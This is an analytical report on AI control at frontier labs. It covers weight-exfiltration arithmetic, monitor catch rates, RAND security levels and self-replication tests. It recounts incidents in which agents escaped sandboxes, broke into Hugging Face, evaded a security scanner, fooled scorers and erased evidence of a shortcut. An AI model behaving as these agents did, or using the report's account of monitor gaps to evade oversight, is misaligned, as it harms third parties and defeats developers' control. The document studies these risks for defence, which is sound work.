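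The argument for reversible threats depends heavily on repeated attempts. In April, Anthropic supported it with a calculation about a model that has n good opportunities to attack and takes each one independently with the same probability. The chance of exactly one attack is highest when that probability is 1/n, where it equals (1 − 1/n)^(n − 1). This falls towards 37% as n grows. At that probability, the chance of either no attack or at least two is 56% for three opportunities and about 63% for large n.

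These figures give less support than they seem to, because they include models that never attack. If models had many opportunities and attacked once on average, 37% would never attack, 37% would attack once and 26% would attack more than once. Of those that attacked at all, 58% would do so only once, and that share would be higher if attacks were rarer. The average must exceed about 1.26 attacks before a model that attacks at all is more likely to attack repeatedly than just once. With longer use, a second attack would eventually come, but the first might already have done its damage.

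Mowshowitz also doubts that dangerous misaligned behaviour would stand out, because Anthropic already detects some misaligned behaviour in its models and tolerates it. A monitor might correctly flag a step towards sabotage, and a reviewer might then dismiss it as the usual overeagerness.

To prevent irreversible harm, monitoring has to catch the model before it succeeds. Suppose each attempt to copy the weights has a 5% chance of succeeding and a 45% chance of triggering an alarm that stops the model permanently. The other 50% of the time, the attempt fails unnoticed and the model tries again. The model's overall chance of success is then 5 ÷ (5 + 45), or 10%. If each attempt instead has a 20% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of triggering the alarm, the overall chance is 40%. This may be why Anthropic saw monitoring as less helpful once it no longer expected failures to be much more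 common than successes.

Anthropic accepts that monitoring after the fact is unsuitable for irreversible actions. Stopping these requires a defence that works before or during the action, such as a second person's approval or a limit on how fast data can leave. But Anthropic rated such measures as weak protection against self-exfiltration. It relied more on its judgements that the model probably would not try to escape and that an escape could do less harm than most of the other pathways. Mowshowitz disagrees that the harm would be limited and is not convinced that Anthropic can reliably stop future attempts.

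A rogue deployment is harder to classify as reversible or irreversible. Staff can shut it down once they find it, but they may be unable to undo what it did in the meantime. In April, Anthropic thought its monitors would probably catch an attempt to set one up before the agent could use it for most other harms. The main exceptions it named were fast harms, such as copying out the weights or tampering with part of the monitoring. Mowshowitz accepts that a deployment as extensive as Anthropic's definition requires would probably attract attention, but the definition leaves out shorter ones.

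### The five threats compared

Anthropic's reports support most of the entries below for code backdoors, weight exfiltration and rogue deployment. The entries for secret theft and tampering are more speculative, because Anthropic has published no current rating for either. The number of steps a threat takes can vary greatly, depending on what access the agent already has.

| Threat | Trace left | Steps | Point of no return | Other defences | Consequence |
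|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code backdoor | A change that stays in the codebase | One or a few edits | Someone uses the flaw, perhaps months later | Later code inspections, limits on network traffic | Easier access for later attacks |
| Weight exfiltration | Requests for access, then a very large transfer | Several, many of them suspicious | A complete copy is outside the company | Approval by a second person, bandwidth limits | A copy of the model that the company cannot control |
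| Secret theft | A message or small transfer that may look routine | As few as one | An outsider has the information or has used the password | Access permissions, replacing stolen passwords | Lost research secrets, or a way into other systems |
| Rogue internal deployment | Continuing use of chips or of privileged access to a model | A launch, then sustained work | The agent does something permanent, possibly soon after launch | Staff who notice missing computing power, safeguards added later | Unsupervised work towards any of the other harms |
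| Tampering with monitoring | A changed setting, missing logs or an unusual silence | As few as one | A later harmful action goes unseen until it is permanent | Separate logs, regular test alarms | A lower chance of stopping whatever comes next |

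## What is known about an AI copying model weights out of a company?

To escape from its developer, a model would have to reach its weights, move a copy out of the company, start the copy on other computers and keep it running. Anthropic describes self-exfiltration in roughly these stages. A human thief also has to complete the first three, so some of the best evidence about those stages comes from work on ordinary theft.

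| Stage | Main obstacles | What a code-backdoor test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the weights | Permissions, approval by a second person, separated networks | At most, how often a reviewer notices a code change that would weaken these obstacles |
| Moving them out | Limits on outgoing traffic, people and programs that watch it | Nothing |
| Running them elsewhere | The need for suitable chips and working software | Nothing |
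| Staying in operation | The cost of computing power, technical faults, people trying to shut the copy down | Nothing |

A backdoor test is somewhat relevant to the first stage because a model might need to change the company's code to get at the weights. A reviewer who is good at finding planted flaws might catch that change. But an agent that already has access wouldn't need to change any code. Anthropic wrote in April that it occasionally gave Mythos Preview relatively sensitive internal access.

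### Why the size of the weights matters

Transfer time is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. If a model's weights take up two terabytes (16 trillion bits), copying them over a connection of 100 megabits a second takes 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Copying a forty-line program of 1,500 bytes over the same connection takes about a tenth of a millisecond.

A programming test has no counterpart to slowing outgoing traffic as a defence against copying model weights, because slower traffic does not stop a flawed program. Someone monitoring outgoing traffic might notice a transfer that lasts nearly two days, even without knowing anything about the agent's task or code.

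However, a thief might not need the whole file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, advises companies to assume that a thief would store each weight in only four bits, because models still work fairly well that way. Many large models also consist partly of separate specialised components, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. If the invented two-terabyte model uses 16 bits per weight, the times shrink as follows.

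| What leaves the company | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights, 16 bits each | 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 18.5 days |
| All the weights, 4 bits each | 500 gigabytes | 11 hours | 4.6 days |
| A quarter of the weights, 4 bits each | 125 gigabytes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |

For this reason, RAND recommends setting traffic limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. In one of its examples, the server holding the weights can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour, so even the 125-gigabyte copy would take about 36 years to move. For researchers who need more output, RAND suggests a looser quota of one gigabyte a month each, with perhaps 50 accounts. An agent that gained control of all 50 could move 125 gigabytes in ten or eleven weeks, so the company would also need a limit on the total. RAND's example of a total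 limit is 1% of the weights per year, at which the same theft would take more than six years.

Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, some considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. AI companies routinely move large models between machines, so a big transfer isn't suspicious in itself. They also send out a great deal of data in their models' answers to customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a defence against theft through those answers that would lengthen the time needed from two days to more than a year.

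### How well companies protect the weights

Anthropic lists ten notable security controls for its weights. One limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments, so moving several terabytes takes longer and is easier to detect. Anthropic gives no figure for the limit, so outsiders cannot redo the calculation above with real numbers. Other controls require a second employee to approve access to the weights and prevent anyone from writing them to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. Staff with privileged cloud access must also log in again every hour.

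Some of the ten controls, such as hardware security keys that protect employees from fake login pages, would do little against an agent that already works inside the company. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that its measures for blocking harmful actions did not directly target the risk pathways. It still thought weight security, together with the sandboxes and blocking monitors it used for its most autonomous agents, made any single escape attempt somewhat unlikely to succeed. It had not tested those sandboxes and monitors against the pathways, and it thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of them.

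Anthropic designed its current level of protection, ASL-3, to stop most attackers who don't work for a state, including criminal groups and corporate spies. It does not claim that ASL-3 stops the most capable state hackers or "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic presumably had employees in mind, but an AI agent with the same access would pose a similar problem. Mowshowitz considers it important that Anthropic's weight security was still at ASL-3 in August, when the company had stronger models than in April.

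RAND's scale has five security levels, each building on the one below. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hackers. SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, but RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet achieve it. SL3 has two independent layers of security, SL4 has four, and SL5 has eight. ASL-3 differs from SL3 despite the similar name. For example, ASL-3 covers only unsophisticated insiders, while SL3 covers insiders in general.

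RAND defined its levels by the abilities of human attackers, so it's unclear which would be enough against an AI agent. An agent inside the company has an insider's access, which suggests SL3. But RAND recommends SL4 against attackers with large stocks of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the defenders. According to Delaney and colleagues, Mythos Preview can find and exploit zero-days by itself. A company that uses such a model internally might therefore need at least some SL4 measures, such as hardware that enforces the limit on outgoing data.

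RAND published its security levels for model weights in 2024. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapted the approach to research know-how, which is rarely stored in a single file and which someone can reveal to outsiders in a short conversation.

### What self-replication tests have found

Researchers have mostly studied the later stages through self-replication tests, in which a model tries to set up a working copy of itself, or of another model, on a new machine. In 2025, a set of tests called RepliBench scored the necessary skills separately. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families. But RepliBench counted a task as solved if any one of ten tries worked, so a model could score 50% with a success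 rate of only 7% per try. Inside a company, the failed tries might set off an alarm.

Air and colleagues, who work with the research group Palisade, tested several of the skills in sequence. They placed an agent on a computer that held a model's weights. They used a single prompt to tell the agent to break into a second computer and install a working copy of the model there. They counted a run as a success if the copy answered requests, and excluded runs in which the agent refused the task.

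Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs (81%, with a 95% confidence interval of 65% to 90%). GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 (33%, with an interval of 20% to 50%), but that excludes 46 runs in which it refused. Counting those, its success rate was 15%. Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model with public weights, also succeeded 33% of the time.

| Model | Runs without refusal | Took control of the target | Copied the weights | Started the copy | Copy answered requests |
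|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |

Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 could all break into the target. Opus 4 usually failed to copy the weights, while Opus 4.5 usually copied them but couldn't get the copy to work. Opus 4.6, released nine months after Opus 4, could usually copy the weights and get the copy to work. In a separate trial, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to one in the United States, then to Finland and India, with each copy breaking into the next machine. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human intervened after the first prompt.

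These success rates don't measure the chance that a model could escape from an AI company. The researchers gave the agent the weights and the address of the target, so it didn't have to get past a company's weight security or search for a suitable machine. Each target had one easily exploited flaw and no further defences, and nothing monitored the traffic. The Claude and GPT models could not copy their own weights, so they copied those of a Qwen model, which took up about 119 gigabytes, roughly a seventeenth of the size of the invented two-terabyte model. In some successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from the first machine, which would be impossible if the weights were secret.

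The tests also provide little evidence about whether copies could stay in operation, because the researchers supplied the machines and nobody tried to shut the copies down. They are better evidence about whether an agent could run the weights on another machine. An agent that had already stolen a small model and found a poorly defended server with the right chips could probably get the model working. The largest models would need more hardware, and only a small share of servers connected to the internet are suitable.

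### Whether models try to escape

A model that can escape may never try. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute's measure of self-replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but that the institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. Models have tried to escape when experimenters gave them a reason. In one experiment, Claude 3 Opus exfiltrated its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents that said its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, it did so in 0.5% of trials.

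Air and colleagues also mention an incident from the system card for Mythos Preview, the document that Anthropic published with the model. The model used real vulnerabilities to break out of a sandbox but did not transfer any weights. Anthropic thinks an actual attempt at self-exfiltration would most likely have a similar cause, with a model working on a long, difficult task setting up a copy of itself elsewhere to get round an obstacle. Anthropic doubts that Mythos Preview would do this, or that it would hide the attempt if it did. Such an attempt would be fairly easy to catch.

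The lack of escape attempts so far may be less reassuring for later models. Mowshowitz argues that a model clever enough to foresee failure will not try a plan until it expects the plan to work, which could be long after it gains the necessary skills. On this view, attempts could begin suddenly. The lack of attempts is also compatible with models having no wish to escape, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

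### The dispute over what an escape would cost

In February, Anthropic judged that an escape would do less harm than most of the other pathways. It also noted that an escaped Claude Opus 4.6 would have to buy or steal computing power while avoiding detection, and might shut down because it ran out of money or made a technical mistake. Anthropic thought its monitoring would more likely than not detect a failed attempt, which would give staff time to add protections.

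Some test results supported Anthropic's confidence in its monitoring. The AI supervisor that read agents' actions flagged 91% of 187 staged attacks in one set and all five in a more realistic set. But Anthropic gives no separate figure for exfiltration. The supervisor also ran on as little as 10% of code edits and commands, although when it ran, it could see earlier actions in the same session.

Anthropic went further and wrote that the benefit of catching Claude in the act arguably outweighed the damage from a successful escape, even without strong controls. One way to examine this claim is to compare expected values. Let *C* be the chance that the attempts end in a catch and *E* the chance that they end in an escape. Let *B* be the benefit of a catch, in reduced future risk, and *H* the harm of an escape. The attempts then reduce risk on balance only if:

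C × B > E × H, or equivalently H ÷ B < C ÷ E

In the earlier example of repeated attempts, the chance of escape was 10% or 40%. With a 10% chance, Anthropic's claim holds as long as an escape is less than nine times as harmful as catching an attempt is beneficial. With a 40% chance, the escape must be less than one and a half times as harmful. The claim therefore gets much weaker as models become better at escaping, even if they would do no more harm afterwards. A more capable model could probably also do more harm.

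In April, Anthropic still counted the limited stakes as a moderate reason for reassurance about Mythos Preview, a considerably stronger model. Anthropic no longer listed the model's limited ability to fund itself as a separate reason, though it still thought that running undetected for long would be near or beyond the limits of the model's abilities. It also argued that a quick response could significantly reduce the damage even if the model escaped on its first attempt.

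A company might find it difficult to respond quickly. Air and colleagues report that each replication in their tests took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an ordinary intrusion. Anthropic watches its systems closely and might notice much sooner, but it would have no control over machines outside the company.

The harm also depends on who else gets the weights. Anthropic's low estimate concerns what the model could do by itself, but the company notes that criminals might find it easier to steal the weights from the outside server than from Anthropic, even if the model's own plans failed. Delaney and colleagues list weight exfiltration as one of the three main harms that internal models could cause, because anyone with a copy could remove its safety training or use it to automate their own AI research. Running a stolen model also costs far less than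 training one. In 2024, RAND cited a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words.

Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's August argument that it could limit the harm from an escape, using Model 2 as his example. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Mowshowitz sees no reason to presume that its escape would be anything other than quite bad. He doesn't estimate the damage himself, but his objection is mainly that Anthropic has not made its case. That objection is stronger for Model 2 than it would have been for Opus 4.6, because the February argument relied partly on Opus 4.6's weakness at long, complex tasks.

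Better evidence about the fourth stage could narrow the dispute. Researchers could put a strong model on a closed network with a small budget and simulated cloud providers that close suspicious accounts. Anthropic's view of the stakes would look more plausible if such models usually ran out of money or lost their machines within days, while Mowshowitz's view would look more plausible if they kept going for weeks and spread faster than defenders could remove them. Knowing how much hardware a compressed copy of a model like Model 2 needs would also help, since that determines how many places it could run.

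It is easier to test whether a company would catch the model. Its security team could have agents try to steal a dummy file the size of the weights, behind the company's real traffic limits, and count the attempts it stopped before a usable part of the file had left. RAND's SL4 measures already include manual and automated exfiltration attempts. Such trials would estimate *C* and *E*, but not the harm others could do with the weights, which depends on who obtains them and how far the stolen model is ahead of publicly available ones.

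## What is known about AI systems taking or leaking secrets?

Model weights are unusually large for a secret. A password is a few dozen characters long, and a sentence or two can reveal the idea behind a training method. Limits on outgoing traffic that would make stealing weights take years would barely slow the theft of these smaller secrets. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents copied a private 731-megabyte file from a Hugging Face user. A file of that size would have fitted within RAND's looser quota, which allows each researcher a gigabyte a month.

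A secret here is any information that its owner wants to keep from a particular recipient, such as a credential (a password or digital key that opens other systems), an unreleased result, a training method or somebody else's data. An agent takes a secret when it obtains information it has no permission to see. It leaks a secret when it passes information to someone who should not have it, even if the agent was allowed to see it. Restricting an agent's permissions can prevent taking, but it does little to stop the agent from leaking information it needs for its job. Staff cannot undo the disclosure of a secret, whereas they can remove a backdoor that nobody has used yet.

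Secrets can also travel through channels that the company wants to keep open. In May 2026, agents at OpenAI began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages. They used credentials OpenAI had given them for downloading packages and at first didn't need to exploit any vulnerability.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested how well several models could attack software. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which did most of what followed. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must exploit that vulnerability to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Under the instructions, an agent that used any other method would fail, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and one Redwood Research employee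 carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Instead, the agents set up a message board in the package store and used the store to reach the internet. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

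On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them on the board. The next day, agents exploited unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to obtain credentials from its production servers. By 13 July they had run their own code on 41 of the company's server processes and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They had also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and messaging platform.

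Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The only customer content that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to ExploitGym or a similar test.

The agents also exposed some of what they took. One uploaded a private archive of test material, in encrypted form, to a public dataset, and a GPT-5.6 Sol agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. The agents were probably using public pages to move data around, but the data's owner still loses control of it.

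Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR's investigators analysed about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and think the agents mainly wanted clues about how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check how they got each flag. They hoped data on Hugging Face would help them fool it. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

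METR's account of the motive is more detailed, but the records were so long that the investigators had to have GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, read much of them. The investigators found errors in its work and expect they missed others.

On either account, the agents chose what to steal based on how useful it looked for their task. A company that ranks its secrets by commercial value might therefore give little protection to what an agent is most likely to take, such as the scoring details of a test.

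### Nine days to find the culprit

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its detection system uses language models to sort through security signals, and a combination of those signals revealed the break-in. The company had shut the agents out by 13 July, two days after they first obtained its production credentials. When it announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible.

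OpenAI had received several earlier signs that something was wrong.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents using the package store as a message board; on-call staff advised that the test run need not stop |
| 5 July | After agents' heavy activity had crashed the store, OpenAI found signs of a break-in and took it offline |
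| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 11 July | Agents obtained credentials from Hugging Face's production servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shut the agents out |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems started an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face |

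OpenAI publicly acknowledged its models' role on 21 July. The company had needed nine days after the theft of the production credentials to connect its agents with the break-in, and its investigation began with an alert about something else the agents had done.

OpenAI's monitors of models' written reasoning did not run on this test, so their coverage *c* in the earlier formula was zero and their catch rate made no difference. Coverage was not the only problem, because people did receive the June alert, correctly traced it to the message board, and let the run continue.

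OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident and improving its monitors' ability to recognise such behaviour, so the monitors might do worse on an unfamiliar kind of theft. OpenAI also now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. At the average pace in Hugging Face's reconstruction, the agents would take about 80 more actions in that time.

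Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised servers and reported the break-in to law enforcement. OpenAI stopped the test, shut down the research model, locked away its weights and paused some training of newer models. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. But, as Transformer points out, OpenAI may have had no duty to report the incident under California's SB 53 or similar state laws.

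A stolen secret can remain useful after the agent that took it has stopped running. On 19 July, agents running on another internal OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had stolen from OpenAI's package store and left behind. They used it to regain administrator access to the store.

### The result that OpenAI wanted kept private

About two months before the Hugging Face break-in, another unreleased OpenAI model leaked a secret. OpenAI designed this model to work alone for very long periods and gave it the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to reduce the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model's weights.

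OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox blocked access to outside sites, so it spent an hour looking for a vulnerability that would let it out. Earlier models had given up at this point, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

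OpenAI says it closed the submission quickly, but doesn't say who noticed it or how long it was public. Other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record-breaking entries cite the leaked method, and together they brought the record down from 3,030 steps to 2,890. One of them came from Claude Opus 4.7, a rival company's model that an outside firm was testing on the same contest. The leak probably did OpenAI little harm, because the method was for a small public contest. But if the model had published a method for training OpenAI's best models, closing the page would have been no more effective.

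The same model also tried to get private solutions that other systems had submitted to a problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it looked for a way round the scanner and told the user so.

OpenAI paused access to the model after incidents like these. It added a monitor that follows a whole session, rather than judging each action separately, and can pause the work. When OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It gives no counts, so outsiders cannot calculate a catch rate. OpenAI restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. According to Transformer, at least ten weeks had passed since the leak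 by that date.

### Why leaks are hard to rule out

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report considered only leaks meant to sabotage the developer, so it would not have counted the GitHub incident as a leak. But any leak is hard to rule out, for reasons the report gives.

Anthropic based much of its reassurance about Claude Opus 4 on claims that the model was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably cover its tracks on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted between interactions. Anthropic accepted that the model might still do something clearly misaligned in rare, isolated cases.

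Rare misbehaviour matters more for leaks than for long schemes. Suppose a model misbehaves in one session out of 100,000, independently each time. Over a million sessions, a company could expect about ten cases, and any one of them could be a leak. If a scheme needed misbehaviour in three particular sessions, the chance of it happening in all three would be one in 10<sup>15</sup>. The gap would be smaller if the same cause made the model misbehave repeatedly.

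A model that cannot cover its tracks can still leak something before staff read the logs. The claim about long tasks also no longer holds for newer models. The GitHub leak came after a model spent an hour looking for a way out of the sandbox, and some of the agents in the ExploitGym test ran for days.

Anthropic judges that leaks are far removed from catastrophe. This is more convincing for research results than for credentials, because at Hugging Face, stolen credentials repeatedly gave the agents access to further systems.

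### The comparison with human insiders

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations should treat AI models as possible insiders. Their memo, from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, is about US government agencies, but the argument also applies to AI companies. An insider has authorised access and causes harm by using it, whether intentionally or not. The model need not have been hostile for either OpenAI incident to fit this definition.

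Government security rules call deliberate disclosures "leaks" and accidental ones "spills". The GitHub incident has features of both. The model deliberately published the result, breaking out of its sandbox to do so, but it was following one set of instructions over another and showed no sign of disloyalty.

Pistillo and colleagues warn that many insider-threat programmes may not cover AI because they define an insider as a person. They recommend testing models in the conditions where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that limit the harm if a model gets past both. They also note that a model that misbehaves in adversarial experiments may not do so in use.

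They go further and call the risk from AI insiders "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human insiders pose. The Hugging Face incident gives reason to doubt this. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board before the attack quickly joined in, though many recognised that it was outside their task. A few agents refused on ethical grounds. Most of the agents were copies of one model, so they shared its weaknesses. A well-designed test of one copy could therefore have revealed something about hundreds of agents, whereas vetting one employee reveals little about the others.

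The comparison also fits only part of the incident. The agents were insiders at OpenAI, where they misused access that the company had given them. But they broke into Hugging Face from outside, so a programme for managing insiders there would probably not have stopped them.

### How often models reach outside a sandbox

Like OpenAI's models, Claude Mythos 5.1 has reached outside a sandbox. An outside partner testing the model saw it exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

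A single incident doesn't show how often a model compromises outside infrastructure. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test to measure this during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. A rate measured with one set of instructions and software may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves with another.

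OpenAI gives only this ratio, not the rates, and a low rate can still produce many incidents. If the rate fell from 50% to 0.5%, for example, agents attempting 10,000 such tasks would still break into outside systems about 50 times. The test also doesn't measure whether a monitor would notice, or whether the model would pass on what it found.

### How far a backdoor score applies

In a code-backdoor test, the experimenters supply the harmful aim, but nobody told OpenAI's models to steal or leak anything. IST similarly concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in, and in intrusions during cybersecurity tests elsewhere, were trying to complete their tasks and showed no sign of a broader goal.

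A model that is only pursuing its task may be easier to catch than one that is trying to hide a flaw. OpenAI found that the agents at Hugging Face discussed their deceptions openly in their reasoning and nearly always aimed to fool the automatic scorer, not human reviewers. In preliminary tests on records of the incident, an AI reviewer already used in OpenAI's coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. If a monitor can find one wrong comparison hidden in forty lines of code, it can probably recognise an undisguised attack. A high catch rate for backdoors is therefore some evidence that a monitor would notice a theft like this one, though that helps only if the monitor is running and someone acts on the alarm.

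We can infer almost nothing about the GitHub leak from the same catch rate, because nothing was wrong with the code. A reviewer looking for flaws would have had good reason to approve it, and other contestants willingly copied it. To recognise the leak, a monitor would have needed the code's destination and OpenAI's instruction to the model to post only to Slack. The usual backdoor test doesn't include a destination or an instruction about who may see the program.

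One episode at Hugging Face came closer to a code backdoor. On 13 July, agents used a stolen key to propose a change to a private code repository, with a description that hid the change's purpose. Nobody merged the change, but the repository's automatic checks had already run the agents' code, which sent a signal over the network. A code-backdoor test would count a rejected change as a success for the monitor, even if the code had already sent out a password during those checks.

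## What is known about AI agents running inside a company without permission?

In a rogue internal deployment, AI agents run on their developer's computers without human knowledge or permission. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did have permission to run, because OpenAI had started them for a test. In a rogue deployment, there may be no test run to stop and no employee expecting results.

In February 2026, Anthropic described two forms of AI agent that could run inside a company without permission. One is a complete copy of the model with its own accelerator chips, the specialised processors that large models need. The other is a client, a program that holds no weights and sends requests to a model the company already runs, but with special privileges. For example, the company's systems might not log the client's requests or limit their number. An agent may need only a stolen credential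 or a changed setting to start a client, whereas starting a complete copy requires access to the weights and enough chips to hold them.

### Why a rogue deployment has to last

Anthropic thought that a rogue deployment inside the company, unlike an escape, would probably not make the weights much easier to steal. It therefore considered such a deployment a significant risk only if the agent could keep working effectively, so its definition requires a sustained period.

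A rogue agent has to keep using chips or sending requests, so staff get a new chance to notice it every day. A code backdoor needs no further activity, because the flaw remains even if the model that planted it stops running. If staff notice the agent on any given day with probability *h*, the chance that it is still running after *t* days is (1 − h)^t, and it runs for 1/h days on average. The daily chances in this table are invented.

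| Daily chance that staff notice | Still running after 7 days | Still running after 30 days | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 74% | 100 days |
| 5% | 70% | 21% | 20 days |
| 20% | 21% | 0.1% | 5 days |

A code-backdoor test does not measure *h*, the daily chance that staff notice an agent that is already running. At most, it indicates how often a reviewer would catch the launch, if launching requires a code change. If the reviewer catches a share *r* of launches, the average running time per attempt is (1 − r)/h. Suppose one company's reviewer catches 80% of launches, but *h* is only 1%. Each attempt then leads to an average of 20 days of rogue activity. That is eight times the average at a company where the reviewer catches only 50% of launches but *h* is 20%, which is 2.5 days.

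These averages assume that the daily chance of detection stays constant. Anthropic gave a reason to expect it to rise: a long-running agent would also have to get past safeguards that the company hasn't planned yet. The chance could fall if the agent learned what attracts attention. Running time is also a poor measure of harm if the agent needs only one night to copy the weights.

### METR's study of four companies

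The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one covering all four.

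METR assessed the agents that the companies were using internally between 16 February and 16 March, whether or not the public had access to them. Outside assessments usually examine one model at the time of its release, but a model could start a rogue deployment months before then.

Like Delaney and colleagues, METR sorted its evidence into means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards).

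METR assessed the agents' means using benchmarks, information from the companies and open-ended challenges. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, such as recreating a complex program in another programming language without seeing its source code, as long as progress was easy to check. They did significantly worse when a challenge required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of what an adversary would do. Starting extra agents is mostly ordinary engineering, but hiding them from people who are looking for them requires the skills in which the agents were weaker.

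The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In one of METR's examples, an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software, then inserted code to erase the evidence, according to Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026). METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, either to complete the task or to appear to have done so. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

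The 44 incidents show that such behaviour occurs, but not how often. METR collected them from public reports, private disclosures and its own tests, and calculating a rate would also require a count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong. The incidents still give some reason to doubt Anthropic's expectation that Mythos Preview would not hide an attempt to copy itself elsewhere to finish a task. The model that erased the evidence of its shortcut came from another company, and the shortcut was minor. But a model that hides a minor shortcut might also hide a copy of itself that it started to help finish a task.

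On opportunity, METR found that the most advanced models relied on reasoning in ordinary language to solve hard tasks, so monitors that read this reasoning would probably work. Companies' existing monitors had caught many real cases of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and could be defeated.

METR's confidence in monitoring rested partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. But training can also affect the reasoning by accident. According to Anthropic's August report, quoted by Mowshowitz, the written reasoning was wrongly exposed to the scoring process in 5.1% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. Anthropic believes this substantially reduced how much monitors could learn from the model's reasoning.

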